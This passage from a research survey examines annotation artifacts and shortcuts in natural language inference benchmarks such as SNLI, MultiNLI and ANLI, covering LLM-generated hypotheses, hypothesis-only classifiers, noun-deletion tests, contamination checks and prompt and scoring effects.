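| The same, with a paragraph as premise | 70.3 ± 0.1 | 67.3 ± 0.0 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 70.3 ± 0.1 | 67.2 ± 0.1 |
| Edit a copy of the premise | 69.6 ± 0.6 | 67.0 ± 0.4 |
| Contrast task | 69.2 ± 0.0 | 66.3 ± 0.6 |

All the alternatives did worse than the original task, by 1.9 to 3.0 points with RoBERTa and 0.4 to 1.4 with XLNet. Most of these gaps are larger than the spread between restarts, but every restart uses the same test examples, so the spread leaves out the variation due to the choice of examples. With RoBERTa, two tasks with very small test sets account for about 1.7 of the 1.9 points by which the original task beat the paragraph version. The evidence that the alternatives are worse is therefore weaker than it looks from the standard deviations, but there is no sign that they are better. RoBERTa trained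 on the alternative three-label datasets also did worse on an expert-written NLI test.

Bowman and colleagues suggest that free writing encourages variety that helps pretraining, and that artifacts are a tolerable side effect. ANLI did not transfer better per example either. RoBERTa averaged 70.5 on SuperGLUE after training on 8,500 pairs sampled from the combined ANLI training data, compared with 71.0 after training on a MultiNLI sample of the same size.

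Vania and colleagues had workers label automatically paired sentences, which produced about twice as many examples as having workers write them for the same money. They trained RoBERTa models on each kind of data and tested them on nine NLI test sets, using the median of ten restarts. The models trained on written data averaged 53.6% and 56.6%, and those trained on automatically paired data averaged 48.7% to 53.8%.

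Gardner and colleagues suggest that when a dataset is made by editing existing examples, the edits should change the label about half the time for each word that changes. In one set of edited yes/no questions, edits changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the single-word correlations disappeared. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the correlations were as common as before. Reversing every label moves a word's association to the other label without removing it. The proof behind the guideline assumes that the words, the edits and the label changes are independent, which Gardner and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for edits made by people.

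## Large language models and the entailment data they write

Language models leave clues to the label in the hypotheses they write. These clues are easy to find because many are the same ones SNLI's crowd workers left. When Vania and colleagues considered generating entailment pairs with GPT-3, they had feared a bias that would be hard to diagnose.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and PaLM 2 the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, changed slightly so that a program could read the output. Each model wrote an entailment, a neutral sentence and a contradiction for a third of the premises in SNLI's training set and for every premise in its evaluation set. This produced 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs per model.

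The researchers checked 300 pairs from each set by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 92.7% of SNLI's, 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's. They dropped PaLM 2's set because they agreed with only 77.0% of its labels.

They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each set. BERT scored 72% on SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the machine-written sets. The BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, 16 points more than on SNLI's own. Naive Bayes, which only counts words, rose from 64% to 82%. Label quality was nearly the same in the two sets, so wrong labels in SNLI cannot explain the difference. GPT-4 evidently used the crowd workers' clues more consistently than the workers had.

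The table lists one common give-away word for each writer and label, how often it occurs in the training hypotheses, and the share of those occurrences that have the label.

| Writer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | Humans (128, 95%) | tall (418, 85%) | sleeping (1,747, 84%) |
| GPT-4 | outdoors (8,182, 97%) | friends (3,439, 94%) | swimming (16,281, 92%) |
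| Llama 2 70B | outdoors (2,390, 93%) | Someone (4,092, 100%) | celebrity (2,359, 92%) |
| Mistral 7B | There (16,707, 99%) | may (3,815, 98%) | sitting (14,564, 83%) |

Each set has about 44,500 hypotheses per label. Roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming, while about 3% of SNLI's mention sleeping. A Naive Bayes classifier using only the ten most informative words scored above 60% on every machine-written set, but on SNLI it barely beat always predicting the majority label.

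### Artifacts without haste

Artifacts like SNLI's can arise without haste. A language model is under no pressure to finish quickly, yet it produced stronger artifacts when given the same instructions as SNLI's workers. A common explanation for SNLI's artifacts is that workers used easy formulas to save time, and haste may still have made their habits worse.

The writing task itself is a more likely cause of the artifacts. A writer who needs a false caption can always name an activity that rules out the one in the photograph, and "swimming in a pool" contradicts most captions just as "sleeping" does. The editing experiment by Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, which changed only the task, also suggests this.

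The worked example in the instructions probably contributed too. Its entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "There" became a sign of entailment in the sets from Mistral and GPT-4. Its contradiction had pets sitting on a couch, and "sitting" and "couch" are among Mistral's strongest signs of contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues had suspected that this example primed SNLI's workers. But Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt, so they could not compare the effects of different examples.

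The number of writers also matters. About 2,500 people wrote SNLI, while a single model generated each machine-written set. The model handled each premise separately, without access to its earlier outputs, so it could use the same phrase ten thousand times. SNLI's help page warned workers against reusing sentences, but a model cannot follow that instruction across separate premises.

The models' training data may also have included SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak compared each machine-written hypothesis with the human one for the same premise and label. On average, only 19% to 25% of the distinct words in the two sentences appeared in both, so the models were not copying, but they could still have learned the corpus's patterns. The researchers had hoped to test this with models whose training text is public, but those models could not write accurate entailments.

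Similar clues in machine-written training data could raise a model's score on SNLI's test set without making it better at inference. Banerjee and colleagues reached their record of 94.7% with a model trained partly on machine-written pairs, but they did not test whether such clues contributed.

### Scores without fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned on SNLI is trained on half a million examples containing the dataset's clues. A general-purpose model that only receives an instruction might not rely on those clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight such general-purpose models on MultiNLI and on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool a model.

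They also built a set of new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some from MultiNLI's instructions and examples and others from instructions that ruled out known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept those whose labels matched the intended one. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

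| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds | New pairs, MultiNLI style | New pairs, without clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 | not run | not run |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 98.2 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 98.2 | 94.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 98.2 | 93.2 |
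| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 98.2 | 93.9 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 98.8 | 98.0 |

The models score between 67% and 89% on MultiNLI, but all score at least 98% on new pairs written in the same style. The new pairs are easier, and the selection removed those with doubtful labels. A model that scores 98% on the new pairs and 72% on MultiNLI can evidently draw simple inferences. Much of its shortfall probably comes from interpreting the labels differently from MultiNLI's annotators, or from how the researchers scored its answers.

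The small OLMo 3 7B beat GPT-4o by seven points on MultiNLI and trailed it by 20 on ANLI. One possible reason is that OLMo's training text contained MultiNLI's training pairs, perhaps rewritten as questions and answers. Those pairs would have taught the model the dataset's conventions without revealing any test answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched only for the evaluation pairs, so they could not have detected this.

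Most published SNLI scores for models without fine-tuning are for older models. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* reports 66.7% for GPT-3.5 and 87.9% for GPT-4o-mini under the same conditions.

### What survives when the nouns are gone

To find out whether the models use superficial clues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from both sentences. People find many of the resulting pairs difficult or impossible to label. If a model still does well, something other than the full meaning must be guiding it. They measured the share of its above-chance accuracy that a model keeps:

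$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

$s$ is the model's accuracy on the changed or intact pairs, and $c$ is chance accuracy, which is one third for three labels. The fine-tuned RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 87.8% on the intact pairs to 72.8% on the changed pairs, so $R = 39.5/54.5$, or 72%.

Every language model that answered directly kept between 36% and 70% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, but the researchers ran it on only 400 pairs per task.

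Clues in the hypothesis are one likely source of what remains. A simple hypothesis-only classifier scored 54.3% on MultiNLI, and the researchers compared the pairs it got right with those it got wrong. When they deleted nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the pairs the classifier got right than on those it got wrong. When they deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", the model lost more on the pairs the classifier got right. The two OLMo models and Qwen followed this pattern, but the other five models mostly did not.

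On the new pairs, all the models behaved alike. The table gives the range of $R$ over the models tested.

| Words removed | MultiNLI-style pairs | Pairs without clues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

On the MultiNLI-style pairs, every model lost more accuracy when the small words were missing than when the nouns were missing. This is good evidence that the models can use the same clues as a classifier trained on MultiNLI, although the design has weaknesses. Most pairs had only one annotator, and the hypotheses without clues were longer. All eight models also saw the same 316 pairs, so their results are not independent.

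The experiment shows which information a model relies on when a sentence is damaged. It is weaker evidence about intact sentences, where the models score only 0.8 to 5 points lower on pairs without clues.

Proebsting and Poliak's finding on another dataset also holds for the machine-written pairs. The hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 65.5% on the new MultiNLI-style hypotheses, 11 points more than on MultiNLI itself.

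### Several misleading features at once

Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, looked for features that push a model towards one label. Of 3,000 MultiNLI pairs with very similar sentences, split evenly among the three labels, GPT-5.1 labelled 40.7% as entailment. Of 3,000 pairs with dissimilar sentences, it labelled 44.0% as neutral.

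They then used templates to write 6,000 pairs, each with five features that favour "entailment". The hypothesis is much shorter than the premise, uses nearly the same words, is close to it in meaning, contains a word such as "might", and refers to someone in a mostly male occupation as "he". In a second set, each pair has three of the five. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and guessing would score 33.3%.

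| Model | Three features | Three features, with reasoning | Five features | Five features, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 81.7 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls quickly as features are added, based partly on Qwen's score of 76.2% on HANS, which controls only word overlap. But HANS has two labels, so guessing scores 50%. On a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, Qwen scored about 52 on HANS, 53 with three features and 30 with five, so only the five-feature set was clearly harder for it.

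The labels in that set are also debatable. In one example, the premise mentions a constable named Alex and the hypothesis calls Alex "he". The researchers label the pair neutral because a constable could be a woman. Most readers would assume that "he" is Alex, just as SNLI's rules assume that both sentences describe one scene. A model that made this assumption would miss the neutral pairs, a third of the set, and could score no more than 67%. The models also made many errors on contradictions, so the ambiguity does not explain all their errors. The main results include no human score for comparison.

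### Answering from knowledge of the world

A model can also guess a hypothesis's label from whether the hypothesis is true. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna et al., 2023) reported that language models tended to call a hypothesis entailed when their training text supported it, even if the premise did not. This error would rarely show up on SNLI because its hypotheses describe anonymous people in photographs.

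Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured a similar effect on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with passages of evidence. With the evidence removed, five models kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks answers), compared with 26% to 51% on MultiNLI without the premise.

A classifier trained only on the BioASQ questions scored 64.5%, just under the majority baseline of 64.9%, so the wording of the questions did not reveal the answers. The models must have already learned much of the biology. That helps someone who wants a correct answer, but it means that a high score does not show that the model used the evidence.

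### Whether the test sets were in the training data

SNLI and MultiNLI have been on the web for years, so a language model's training data may include test pairs and their labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this on MultiNLI and ANLI.

One check tested whether Qwen3.8-27B could supply a word hidden from each pair. The model recovered 56.3% of the hidden words in MultiNLI, but it could often copy the word from the other sentence. When only words that occurred nowhere else in the pair were hidden, it recovered 29.0%, about the same as in ANLI's three rounds (26.6% to 34.0%).

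They also searched the public pretraining text of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same family as OLMo 3, for exact matches to any run of 13 words from each sentence.

| Dataset | Premises found | Hypotheses of 13 words or more found |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 21% | 18 of 448 |
| ANLI round 1 | 72% | 10 of 273 |
| ANLI round 2 | 71% | 5 of 218 |
| ANLI round 3 | 34% | 3 of 228 |

The premises in ANLI's first two rounds come from Wikipedia, which any large collection of web text contains. The hypotheses were written for the benchmarks, so finding them in training data would be better evidence of a leak, but they rarely appeared there.

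Predictions on pairs whose premise appeared in the training text were no more robust to missing or shuffled words than predictions on other pairs. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a difference unlikely to arise by chance, some in each direction, when about 4 would be expected if there were no effect.

These checks make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the models' robustness on MultiNLI. They cannot rule out leaks in general, because the search misses reworded copies and the training text of the commercial models is secret. There appears to be no similar check of SNLI.

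Other benchmarks have leaked more visibly. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used web searches and a language model to look for exact copies of multiple-choice questions online. They estimate that 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, are there. Their detector agreed with human annotators on 71% of the questions they checked, so the figure is rough.

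### Testing other benchmarks with part of the input

The hypothesis-only test works for any benchmark in which part of the input should be useless on its own. For a multiple-choice test, this means hiding the question and showing only the possible answers.

A model that sees only the answer choices can pick the right one for a good reason or a bad one. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the choices are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it worked out that the question must be about recycling, in which case it has largely solved the original problem.

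Hypothesis-only scores don't show whether a model relied on a writing habit or made a sound inference about the missing text. Balepur and colleagues separate the two cases by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer from the choices alone and then guess the question. An item has a shortcut if the models pick the right answer but guess a different question. The best automatic judge of whether two questions match agreed with people 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut". By this test, 21% of the items in SIQA, a crowdsourced benchmark of social common sense, have shortcuts.

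In a simpler audit, *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on six surface features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negations and hedging words. On the newer two-choice version of TruthfulQA, this classifier told correct answers from incorrect ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation contributed most, though some of that signal is legitimate because the right response to a misconception is often a denial.

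They ran the same features on 13 other benchmarks, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and compared AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Benchmark | What it tests | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spotting invented answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spotting invented medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Entailment | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 0.525 |
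| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.509 |

HaluEval's false answers average 11.2 words and its correct answers 2.3, so length alone is nearly enough to tell them apart. The six features predict labels better on MultiNLI than on SNLI, the reverse of the hypothesis-only results. They count negations but don't track individual words, so they miss "sleeping" and "vacation", which reveal many of SNLI's labels.

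Namjoo and colleagues removed the TruthfulQA pairs that contributed most to the leak. The remaining 476 of the 790 pairs have an AUC of 0.528.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an entailment benchmark on Southeast Asian culture, also reports a hypothesis-only check. Two versions of Gemma 3 27B had F1 scores of 21% to 29% without the premise and 77% to 88% with it. Because random guessing would score 33.3%, the paper treats the low scores as a sign that the benchmark is robust against simple artifacts. But a model that gave every pair the same label would have an F1 of about 17%, averaged over three balanced labels, so the low scores may only mean that Gemma mostly gave one answer. If the researchers only prompted Gemma, as appears likely, it also could not have learned the dataset's patterns. Training a classifier on the benchmark's hypotheses would be a stronger test.

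### The prompt and the scoring program

Much of the variation between laboratories in results for fine-tuned models came from settings and code. Two laboratories that download the same language model now start from identical weights, but each still chooses its own prompt, the examples in it and the method for turning the output into a label.

Sun and colleagues changed these while keeping the model fixed. They ran three models with no labelled examples in the prompt, then with three examples from MultiNLI's training set. They also tried *batch calibration*, which uses a batch of inputs to estimate how strongly the model favours each label, then corrects for that bias. The table gives accuracies averaged over three runs.

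| Model | Test | No examples | Three examples | Three examples and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | MultiNLI | 86.3 | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MultiNLI | 82.6 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiNLI | 72.8 | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | HANS | 76.2 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | HANS | 73.7 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HANS | 65.5 | 69.9 | 70.9 |

Llama's MultiNLI score rose by 5.6 points with no change to its weights. That gain is several times the shortfall of a typical ESIM reimplementation. The larger models' scores changed by about two points. On the five-feature test, Gemma's score rose from 46.7% to 59.6% with three examples.

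Adding examples to the prompt does not always improve accuracy. OLMo 3 32B scored 90.8% on MultiNLI with no examples and 89.0% with five, though Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the five-example test on a sample of only 2,000 pairs. Both scores include a correction for the model's preference for particular labels.

They also found that the scoring rule could change the conclusion of an experiment. The usual rule picks the label to which the model gives the highest score. Some models favour one label whatever the input, especially when the text is damaged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs without nouns. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract each label's average score over the whole test set before choosing:

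$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_k \left( s_{ik} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_{jk} \right)$$

$s_{ik}$ is the score that the model gives label $k$ for pair $i$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. With nouns removed from the pairs, DeepSeek kept 22% of its above-chance accuracy under the usual rule and 49% after the correction. The correction also raised OLMo 3 32B's accuracy on intact MultiNLI pairs, with no examples in the prompt, from 89.3% to 90.8%. It uses no correct labels, but it needs the whole test set at once and works best when the labels are about equally common, as they are in MultiNLI.

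A label preference may also explain a low score in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026). An untuned model with 0.8 billion parameters, scored by the likelihood of each label, got 34.3% on SNLI, exactly the majority baseline. It got the same score when the researchers replaced the sentences with graphs, so it probably gave every pair the same label. The paper concludes that fine-tuning supplied all of the final system's competence, but a score corrected for label preference might have shown some ability in the original model.

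Scores from different papers are not enough to rank models that perform similarly. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% on MultiNLI in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, a percentage point above the larger GPT-4o in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis' tests. The gap is within the sampling error of their 2,000 pairs, and the two studies used different prompts.

Older kinds of variation remain. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first repeated fine-tuning experiments that they had published with two colleagues in 2021 and 2022. All eight MultiNLI scores came within 0.6 points of the originals. On RTE, a RoBERTa model trained on sentences without nouns had a published accuracy of 47.3%, but the new runs averaged 62.9%. The original model had apparently answered "entailment" every time, since 131 of the 277 pairs in the development set, or 47.3%, are entailments.
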